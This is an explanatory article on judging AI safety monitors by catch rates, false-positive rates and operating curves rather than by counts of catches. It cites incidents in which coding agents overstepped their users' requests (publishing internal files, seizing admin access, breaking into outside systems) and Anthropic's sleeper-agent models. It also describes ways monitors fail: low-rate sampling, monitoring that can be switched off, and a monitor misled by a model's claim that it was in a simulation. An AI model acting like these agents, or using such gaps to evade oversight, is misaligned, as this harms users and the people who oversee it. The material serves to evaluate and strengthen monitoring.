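# Judging AI monitors by operating curves rather than counts of successful catches

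## What a count of catches leaves out

An AI monitor examines what an AI system does and flags some of it as dangerous or dishonest. The monitor can be a person or a fixed rule, but it is usually a classifier (a model trained to sort cases into categories) or a general language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common arrangement, in which a language model receives a task and another model's answer or trajectory (the record of its steps), then labels it as misbehaviour or benign.

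Monitors can act at different points, and some check an action before it runs. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks its user to approve risky commands, and users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. File reads and edits inside the project go through unchecked, but the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage, and blocks any it flags.

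Other monitors work offline, on transcripts of actions an agent has already taken. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers the monitors that AI companies use on their own internal agents. Separate models flag suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers decide which of those are worrying. Monitors are also used in code review. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) alongside offline monitoring of Claude Code. In red-teaming, where testers attack a model on purpose, a classifier often decides which attacks succeeded.

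Developers often report a monitor's results as a list of successes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "Three incidents auto mode prevented inside Anthropic". In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have stopped training jobs in progress. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The passage includes no figures for similar actions that got through or for harmless actions that the classifier blocked.

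### Four outcomes and four rates

A harmful case is an action or transcript that the monitor should flag, and a harmless case is one it should let pass. An action can be harmful without being malicious, as in one of Anthropic's examples, where an agent deletes a code repository's remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches".

A monitor's yes-or-no verdict on a case has four possible outcomes. The monitor can flag a harmful case (a catch, or true positive) or let it pass (a miss, or false negative). It can also flag a harmless case (a false alert, or false positive) or let it pass (a true negative).

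Suppose testers plant 100 attacks among 10,000 harmless cases and run three monitors over all 10,100. Monitors A and B each catch 90 attacks. Monitor C flags every case.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks flagged, of 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Harmless cases flagged, of 10,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Alerts in total | 140 | 2,090 | 10,100 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 100% |
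| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | 64% | 4% | 1% |

By count of catches, C is the best of the three and A and B are tied. The rates tell them apart, and each rate has its own denominator:

- **Catch rate** is catches divided by all harmful cases, 90/100 for A. Other names for it are true-positive rate, recall and sensitivity. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate.
- **False-positive rate** is false alerts divided by all harmless cases: 50/10,000 for A and 2,000/10,000 for B.
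- **Precision** is catches divided by all alerts, 90/140 for A and 90/2,090 for B. It is the chance that an alert, picked at random, is real.
- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is harmful cases divided by all cases examined. Here it is 100/10,100, or about 1%, and it belongs to the traffic and not to any monitor.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. Monitor A has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but 36% of its alerts are false (50 of 140). The same monitor produces a larger share of false alerts where misbehaviour is rarer.

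Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is little help. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct in 10,000 of the 10,100 cases, or 99%, but would catch no attacks. Medicine has a better convention. The review *Medical Diagnostic Tests* calls for reporting sensitivity and specificity together, each with a confidence interval. Sensitivity is the catch rate and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so the pair gives the same information as a catch rate and its false-positive rate.

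### Thresholds and operating curves

Many monitors give each case a suspicion score and flag it if the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose monitor A scores cases from 0 to 100 and the figures above come from a threshold of 70. At a threshold of 90, it might catch only 70 attacks and flag 5 harmless cases. At 50, it might catch 96 attacks and flag 400 harmless cases. The monitor's ability to tell attacks from ordinary work is the same at all three thresholds.

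A monitor's catch rate and false-positive rate at one threshold form an operating point. Monitor A's operating points include (70%, 0.05%), (90%, 0.5%) and (96%, 4%). All of a monitor's operating points together form its operating curve, usually drawn with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis. Engineers developed the method for radar in the Second World War, which is why the curve's older name is the "receiver operating characteristic", or ROC, curve.

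Every such curve runs from a threshold above all the scores, where the monitor flags nothing, to a threshold at the bottom, where it flags everything, as monitor C does. Any developer can therefore reach 100 catches out of 100 by lowering the threshold, so a high catch count is impressive only when considered alongside the false alerts that came with it. A fair comparison between two monitors therefore holds the false-positive rate equal.

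Auto mode's two-stage classifier provides a real pair of operating points. The first stage is a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted.

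| | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Over 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block 850 and the full pipeline would block 40, but the pipeline would miss about five more of 52 dangerous actions. The pipeline differs in its use of extra reasoning as well as its level of caution, so the two points do not strictly lie on one curve. A reader who saw only the first stage's 93% catch rate, or only the pipeline's 0.4% false-positive rate, would think too highly of the system. Anthropic published both error rates and called the pipeline's 17% miss rate "the honest number".

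Even the 17% figure is imprecise. It represents about nine of 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

### The missing denominators

Take the sentence "our monitor caught 90 incidents last quarter". It is a numerator, and it could belong to any of several fractions.

Most obviously, a count of catches leaves out how many harmful cases there were to catch. A monitor that caught 90 cases caught 90% of them if there were 100, but only 1% if there were 9,000. Testers who plant attacks know the total because they chose it, but nobody knows it in live traffic, and substitutes for it can mislead. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flag independently, but this comparison covers only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, which is probably easier to catch. GovAI objects that the result means little if employees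 notice only the obvious cases.

People can estimate the misses directly by reviewing a sample of the cases that the monitor did not flag, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes among the duties of human owners. This takes a lot of work when misses are few. Monitor A leaves 9,960 cases unflagged, and 10 of them are attacks. A random sample of 500 would more often than not contain none of the 10.

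"Our monitor caught 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands" is more informative than a count alone because it includes a denominator, but it leaves out the harmless cases. The figures come from the August 2026 auto mode announcement. A research vendor swapped one permission prompt in each of 1,053 coding sessions for a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of those commands. The announcement gives no false-positive rate for the same test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% false-positive rate in the earlier results gives some reason to think auto mode is nowhere near blocking everything. But that rate came from other cases and an earlier version of the system, so it can't be combined with the 89% to give an operating point.

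A count of catches also leaves out how many alerts the team had to check. "Our monitor brought 90 real incidents to our safety team" is true of both A and B. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team needs 23 hours for A's alerts and nearly 350 for B's. A team with 40 hours to spare that checked B's alerts in random order would get through about a ninth of them and find about 10 of the 90 attacks.

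Large developers already have far more alerts than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts Anthropic's volume at roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Automated filters narrow down the flagged transcripts before human review, so "caught" might mean that the first monitor flagged a case or that a person eventually saw it. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions) but not how often those transcripts reach human review. If later filters dropped a third of monitor A's 90 catches, people would see 60.

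A report can also give the number of alerts without saying how many were catches. In its announcement, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial by the classifier, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure is evidence of neither, because a denial is only an alert. Without knowing how many denials were correct, a reader can't distinguish a useful classifier from one that interrupts harmless work in a tenth of sessions.

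The last denominator, and the easiest to forget, is how much of the activity the monitor examined. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. The count was accurate for that scan, but the search that assembled the transcripts had missed a group containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then expanded the scan to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

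Partial coverage is common in routine monitoring too. According to a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by ai.rud.is (2026), one monitor samples 0.02% of the traffic in its lowest-priority category. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the relevant classifiers did not run on around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

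The share of all harmful activity that a monitor catches equals its catch rate multiplied by the share of harmful activity it examines. A monitor with a 90% catch rate that reads a random 0.02% of traffic will catch about one harmful case in 5,600. This estimate holds only if the sampling is random. If an agent can switch the monitoring off, harmful activity may collect in the part that nobody examines, and the true share caught would be lower. Anthropic's system had simple ways to switch the monitoring off, according to ai.rud.is.

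### What a bare count does establish

Epidemiologists have long worked with counts that lack good denominators. *Community-based surveillance of norovirus disease* reviewed 45 publications and found that only 19 estimated incidence. Some of the others lacked a figure for the population under surveillance, which is needed to calculate a rate. Such counts can still be useful. Canada's system for collecting reports of illness after vaccination suffers from under-reporting, but *National safety monitoring of vaccines* treats it as essential for spotting reactions too rare to show up in clinical trials.

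The three auto mode incidents are good evidence that a coding agent will sometimes try to publish internal documents or take far more access than its user asked for, even with no attacker involved. They also show that the classifier can stop some of these actions. If people have confirmed each incident, the count is a lower bound on how many occurred, and even one confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something.

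Individual cases can also expose a weakness that a catch rate would not explain. When Anthropic ran newer monitors over its three main security incidents, the new offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the reason for this miss is still useful to know.

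Counts are least reliable when used to track a trend. The number of catches rises if agents misbehave more, but also if someone lowers the threshold or points the monitor at more traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covers most other forms of internal agent use. Catches would probably rise after such a change even if the agents behaved as before. A count of zero is the hardest to interpret, since a monitor that never flags anything would always produce it.

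## Why two monitors must be compared at the same false-positive rate

A monitor that scores cases produces two score distributions, one for harmful cases and one for harmless ones. The distributions nearly always overlap, because some attacks look ordinary and some harmless work looks suspicious. Together they determine the whole operating curve.

A monitor's scores s have density f₁(s) among harmful cases and f₀(s) among harmless ones. At threshold t, its catch rate is the share of f₁ at or above t, and its false-positive rate is the share of f₀ at or above t.

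Lowering the threshold t slightly flags the cases that score just below it. This raises the catch rate in proportion to f₁(t), the density of scores among harmful cases, and the false-positive rate in proportion to f₀(t), the density among harmless ones. The slope of the operating curve at that point is therefore f₁(t)/f₀(t), the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at first, because almost all of the highest-scoring cases are harmful, and flattens once the threshold reaches scores that are common for ordinary work. If the two distributions were identical, the curve would be a diagonal line, and the monitor would have to flag 10% of all cases to catch 10% of attacks.

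### The best possible monitor at a given budget

The likelihood ratio also settles which cases a monitor should flag. Suppose an agent's actions come in four kinds:

| Kind of action | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes audit logs | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Uses a credential nobody gave it | 30% | 1.5% | 20 |
| Downloads an unknown package | 20% | 8% | 2.5 |
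| Anything else | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

With a false-positive budget of 2%, the best policy is to flag the first two kinds, which catches 70% of harmful cases. Flagging package downloads would add only 2.5 points of catch rate per point of false positives, compared with 20 or 80 for the first two kinds. With a budget of 1%, the best policy is to flag every log deletion and a random third of the credential cases, which catches 50% of harmful cases.

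The general result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Let x be everything the monitor observes about a case, and let Λ(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless). Suppose the monitor flags a case when Λ(x) > k, with the cutoff k set so that it flags harmless cases with probability α, the false-positive budget. (Cases exactly at the cutoff may have to be flagged at random, as in the 1% example.) No rule with a false-positive rate of α or less has a higher catch rate.

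A rival rule with the same false-positive rate can't catch more harmful traffic than the likelihood-ratio rule, as the cases on which the two rules disagree show. Because the false-positive rates are equal, the cases that only the rival flags contain the same share of harmless traffic as the cases that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags. The rival's extra cases all have ratios of k or less, so the share of harmful traffic they contain is at most k times as large as that harmless share. For the likelihood-ratio rule's extra cases, it is at least k times as large.

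By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, there is a best rule for each false-positive rate, so "the best monitor" may not refer to anything until somebody fixes that rate. The lemma can't show that any actual monitor is the best one, because nobody knows the true probabilities for AI misbehaviour. The best rule also depends on what the monitor observes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may do better than one that reads only its commands.

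Engineers applied the lemma to detection problems in the early 1950s. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is pure noise or contains a signal. They showed that a receiver whose output is the likelihood ratio is optimal under several criteria then in use, including Neyman and Pearson's. The observer then picks an operating level, a choice they said depends on the permissible false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the two errors.

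Peterson and Birdsall's paper is also an early source for the term "receiver operating characteristic". Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024) traced the name to reports from 1953 and found no evidence that anyone used such curves during the war, although their origin is usually placed in wartime radar. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception, and David Green and John Swets developed it into a general theory of how people detect sounds and other stimuli. Green and Swets's 1966 book became a standard reference.

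Psychologists wanted signal detection theory because it separates two things that a raw score mixes together. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls them discriminability, the observer's ability to tell signal from noise, and bias, the observer's readiness to answer "yes". A monitor also has discriminability, which depends on its scores, and bias, which depends on its threshold.

### A worked comparison

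In a new example, monitor A catches 90% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 10%, and monitor B catches 70% at 1%. A catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alerts, so these figures don't show which monitor is better.

An answer requires some assumption about the scores. The standard one is that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with the same spread. Measure scores so that harmless cases have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful cases have mean d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means less overlap. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then every operating point of a monitor satisfies

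z(catch rate) = d′ + z(false-positive rate)

so a single operating point is enough to find d′, and d′ gives all the others.

For A, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 2.56. For B, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.01) = −2.33, so d′ = 2.85, which means B separates the two kinds of case better. At B's false-positive rate of 1%, the z-score of A's catch rate would be 2.56 − 2.33 = 0.23, a catch rate of about 59%, compared with B's 70%. At A's false-positive rate of 10%, the z-score of B's catch rate would be 2.85 − 1.28 = 1.57, a catch rate of about 94%, compared with A's 90%. Under this assumption, B catches more than A at every shared false-positive rate.

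Some common one-number summaries rank the worse monitor, A, higher because they depend on where each monitor's developer set the threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that pass, is 90% for A and 84.5% for B. The catch rate minus the false-positive rate is 80 points for A and 69 for B.

The 59% and 94% are estimates of what A and B would do, because they depend on the equal-spread assumption. Equal spread requires the curve to have a slope of exactly 1 when both axes use the z scale. Swets, reviewing measures of detection in 1986, found that observed curves tend to be straight lines on those axes, but with slopes that vary. Developers who have the raw scores don't need the assumption, because they can move the threshold and count the results.

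### The argument for matching

The case for a matched comparison rests on four premises:

1. A monitor's catch rate depends on its threshold as well as on how well its scores separate harmful from harmless cases.
2. Users can move the threshold at almost no cost.
3. Users have a false-positive budget that comes from their own circumstances, such as review hours or patience with interruptions, and it stays the same whichever monitor they choose.
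4. Within that budget, users want as many catches as possible.

Users should set each monitor's threshold to the false-positive rate they can tolerate, then choose the monitor that catches more. They can't identify that monitor from catch rates measured at different false-positive rates, because a difference of 20 points may come from the threshold alone.

A monitor's catch rate and false-positive rate both depend on its threshold, as a matter of arithmetic. Users can move the threshold of any monitor that gives a graded score. They can't do this with a fixed rule, and can only partly do it with a human reviewer or a language model that answers yes or no, so these monitors may have only one known operating point. Such a monitor can still be compared with one that gives scores, by setting the scoring monitor to the same false-positive rate and comparing catch rates there.

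The premises about the budget hold only for some users. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the objective for monitoring AI agents in two ways. The Neyman–Pearson form maximises the catch rate subject to a false-positive rate of at most α, which suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. The other form maximises the value of catches minus a penalty for each false alert and the cost of running the monitor. It suits a team that could hire more reviewers.

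### When matching is unnecessary, or isn't enough

If one monitor has both more catches and fewer false positives than another, the two can be compared without matching their false-positive rates. A monitor that catches 92% at a 3% false-positive rate is better than monitor A at its published setting, where it catches 90% at a 10% false-positive rate. But this result applies only to those two settings, and monitor A might still be better at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

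That can happen because operating curves sometimes cross. Consider a monitor D whose harmful cases have a mean score of 3.2 but twice the spread of the harmless ones. It finds some attacks blatant and gives others scores typical of ordinary work. The same normal model gives these catch rates:

| False-positive rate | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 30% | 41% | 52% |
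| 1% | 59% | 70% | 67% |
| 5% | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| 10% | 90% | 94% | 83% |

Monitor B is better than monitor A at every false-positive rate. But the curves for B and D cross at a rate of about 0.6%, so a company that can tolerate 1% should choose B, and one that can tolerate only 0.1% should choose D. A comparison at one false-positive rate is valid at that rate, but it is weak evidence about which monitor is better at a rate ten times lower.

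Users can also mix monitors, for example by tossing a coin for each case to decide whether A or B judges it, with both at their published settings. This mixture catches 80% at a false-positive rate of 5.5%, halfway along the straight line between the two operating points. A biased coin can give any other point on that line. This mixture is a poor choice because B alone would catch about 89% at the same false-positive rate. Near a point where two curves cross, a mixture can beat both monitors, but for B and D the gain is only about half a percentage point.

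Mixing is more useful for placing a yes-or-no rule on the chart. If a rule catches 60% at a 2% false-positive rate, acting on a random half of its alerts catches 30% at 1%. This is a low floor on what the rule can offer at a 1% budget, because discarding alerts at random is about the least efficient way to reduce them.

A team short of reviewers should compare monitors at equal review time rather than at the same false-positive rate, because some false alerts take longer to clear than others. Suppose two monitors each read 10,000 harmless cases. The first has a false-positive rate of 1%, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to clear each of its 100 false alerts, or almost 17 hours in total. The second has a rate of 3%, but it points to the exact suspicious step, so each of its 300 false alerts takes three minutes, or 15 hours in total. If the monitors block actions instead of sending them for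 review, the number of interruptions matters more, and they should be compared at the same false-positive rate.

Some uses call for a fixed miss rate rather than a fixed false-positive rate. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) tests privacy attacks both ways. For audits, where a false accusation is harmful, it uses the catch rate at a low false-positive rate. For screening, it fixes a low miss rate and measures how many negatives the method correctly clears. An AI developer that can't tolerate missing more than 1% of instances of some catastrophic action should likewise compare monitors by how many false alerts they raise when the miss rate is held to 1%.

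Where both errors have known costs, users can match on total cost. Landy derives the best cutoff for this case. Simplified, it is to flag a case when

Λ(x) ≥ (harmless cases per harmful case) × (cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 500 false alerts. The likelihood-ratio cutoff is then about 2. In the normal model, A reaches this cutoff at a false-positive rate of about 6.0% and B at about 4.8%, so the fairest comparison of the harm from errors sets the two monitors to different false-positive rates. Over a million cases, A's errors would be as bad as 138,000 false alerts and B's as bad as 107,000.

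### What counts as the same rate

Two monitors with a stated false-positive rate of 5% may not be comparable, often because the rates are measured over different units, such as actions and tasks. An agent may take dozens of actions in a task, and each one could trigger a false alert. Gao calculates that if each action independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the monitor flags 22.6% of harmless tasks with five actions, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Real actions within a task resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can't fall below 5%. A monitor with a 5% rate per action can therefore flag far more harmless tasks than one with a 5% rate per task.

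The false-positive rate a developer aims for can also differ from the rate users get. Developers usually set a threshold on one batch of harmless cases and apply it to others. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-positive rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. A comparison should use the rates measured on the test, since a monitor that exceeds its intended rate will appear to catch more. It should also keep everything else equal. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does this for several monitors that watch a model's output step by step. It gives them all the same signal and calibration data, and counts false alarms over whole safe sequences.

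Small tests can't support a low threshold in the first place. Gao gives a formula for the fewest independent harmless cases that can establish, with confidence 1 − δ, a threshold whose false-positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 harmless cases. A 1% rate takes 299, and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold must be set at the highest harmless score in the sample, which may be so high that the monitor catches very little. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% rate, and reported no operating point instead of presenting zero false alarms as a success.

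### How AUROC can mislead

Researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the operating curve, instead of choosing a false-positive budget. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The area is also the average catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Equal weighting is a problem because a busy monitor may have to operate between 0 and 1%, a range that makes up only a hundredth of the average. A monitor could catch nothing at false-positive rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

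The invented monitors show a milder version of this. In the normal model, B's AUROC is only slightly higher than A's (0.978 versus 0.965), but B catches 11 percentage points more at a 1% false-positive rate. D has the lowest AUROC of the three, 0.924, but the highest catch rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested ways of detecting harmful requests from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. All the methods trained on labelled examples had AUROCs above 0.96, but at a 1% false-positive rate their catch rates varied by up to 34 points from model to model.

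Gao also reports results for monitors that read activations. One that recognises high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Another that predicts refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, and caught 72% at the same false-positive rate. The tasks were different, so the second isn't necessarily the better monitor, but a reader couldn't have guessed the catch rates from the AUROCs. On AgentDojo, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting.

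The monitor caught none of the 38 cases, but with so few cases its true catch rate could be as high as about 9%. Gao had planned on at least 40 and labelled the test insufficient. The AUROC also covers single attempts by the agent, while the catch rate covers cases of ten attempts each, and this difference may explain part of the gap. Even so, few people would expect a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 to have a catch rate below 10%.

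### The sleeper-agent probes

A well-known 2024 result illustrates the same point on a single curve. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Its researchers then tried to predict from the activations, before the model answered, whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

To build their probe, they fed the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction in activation space, and they scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. These simple probes had AUROCs above 99%.

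A reader on an online forum then asked researchers who present misalignment detectors to report catch rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the operating curve with logarithmic axes. On an ordinary axis, everything below 1% is squeezed into a hundredth of the width. On a logarithmic one, the step from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as the step from 1% to 10%. A reply supplied the figures for the main probe:

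| False-positive rate | Catch rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

Over 100,000 harmless prompts, a 5% false-positive rate would produce 5,000 false alerts, while a 0.1% rate would produce 100. A team that could handle only 100 false alerts would miss about three-quarters of the dangerous prompts, even though the probe's AUROC rounds to 99%.

Anthropic was careful in other respects. It calculated false-positive rates separately for coding questions and general ones, and reported the worse result. It also warned that the signal might be so easy to find because of how the researchers inserted the bad behaviour, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. One of its checks supports this worry, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. No choice of metric would fix this problem, because an operating curve describes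 how a monitor does on the test cases, which may be unlike real ones.

### How privacy research changed its reporting

The standards in the forum request come from research on membership inference. A membership-inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a model's training data. Like a monitor, the attack scores each case and applies a threshold.

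Researchers studying membership inference used to report average measures. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that papers gave accuracy, precision and recall for members but left out high false-alarm rates among non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) changed the practice with *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which asks readers to imagine two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is useless.

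They then re-ran published attacks on the same models. A simple attack by Yeom and colleagues, which guesses that a record is a member if the model's error on it is low, had a balanced accuracy of 59.4% on a standard set of images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members, and its most confident 1% of guesses were right only 48% of the time. An attack by Long and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of only 53.5% but identified 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate. Balanced accuracy therefore ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for anyone who needed reliable identifications.

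Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the catch rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, along with the full curve on logarithmic axes. They also built a new attack on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, estimating the likelihood ratio by training many models with and without each record. The attack identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Much of the field then adopted the catch rate at a low false-positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes it as the primary measure in recent work, and *LeakBoost* (2026) reports AUROC only as a supplement. *Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (2025) objects that what counts as a "low" rate depends on the size of the test, because 0.1% of 1,000 harmless cases is a single false positive. For the same reason, the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting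 the catch rate at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% only when the test is large enough. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that the measure ignores prevalence, so it doesn't give the precision of an alert.

The precedent applies only in part to AI monitors. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, and its misses do little harm to the attacker, but a monitor's misses are dangerous. Catching 2% of attacks with no false alerts would be a poor result for a monitor, even though a 2% catch rate with no false positives would be good for a privacy attack. Low false-positive rates matter for monitors because harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones and someone has to deal with the alerts. Developers should therefore report results at the false-positive rates their users can handle, which need not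 include 0.1%.

### Other summaries, and the case for AUROC

Partial AUROC measures the area under the curve over a chosen range of false-positive rates. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use a version called logAUC for their strongest classifiers. It covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, puts them on a logarithmic axis and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Averaging over a range makes the measure less noisy than a catch rate at one point. But when two monitors' curves cross, the choice of range can still change which one scores higher. From 0.1% to 10%, monitor B would have a logAUC of about 0.69 and D about 0.67, but over the lower half of that range D would score higher.

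A detection error tradeoff plot contains the same information as the operating curve, but shows the miss rate against the false-positive rate, usually with both axes on the z scale. It spreads out the corner where both errors are small and makes it easy to see where curves cross. Monitors that fit the equal-spread model appear as parallel straight lines.

AUROC has advantages. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which someone may have set badly, and it doesn't change with the prevalence of harmful cases. Because it compares every harmful case with every harmless one, it can be used on tests far too small to estimate a catch rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If one monitor's curve lies above another's everywhere, AUROC ranks them correctly, as it does with A and B. It is a sensible first measure for a researcher who wants to know whether there is any signal at all, or which of twenty early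 designs to develop.

The area under the curve is less suited to choosing a monitor to use, even when the monitor only ranks cases and has no threshold. A team that reads down a ranked list until it runs out of time has in effect set a threshold at the last case it read. If it reads 200 of 100,000 transcripts, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.2%, and nearly all of the area under the curve lies at higher rates.

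## How rare misbehaviour sets the false-positive budget

Prevalence decides how many false alerts a monitor raises for each catch. Out of N cases, of which a share π are harmful, a monitor makes πN × catch rate catches and raises (1 − π)N × false-positive rate false alerts. Dividing the catches by all the alerts gives the precision:

precision = (π × catch rate) / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

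Take a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, and run it over a million cases:

| Prevalence | Harmful cases | Catches | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes over the last three rows. Precision collapses because there is less and less to catch.

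Improving the catch rate does little to raise precision. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 8% to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would lift it to 15%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to be roughly the catch rate times the prevalence. At this monitor's 90% catch rate, that is 0.09% when one case in 1,000 is harmful, and 0.0009% when one in 100,000 is.

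The precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. The formula can convert such results to a realistic prevalence only if the catch rate and false-positive rate stay the same in live traffic, and they may not. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues built had a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, but this ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless cases looked suspicious.

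### The argument from intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security long before anyone monitored AI agents. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. A fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

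Axelsson imagined a small network with a few dozen workstations that produces a million log records and has two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are harmful. If the detector catches every harmful record and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of harmful records at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are real.

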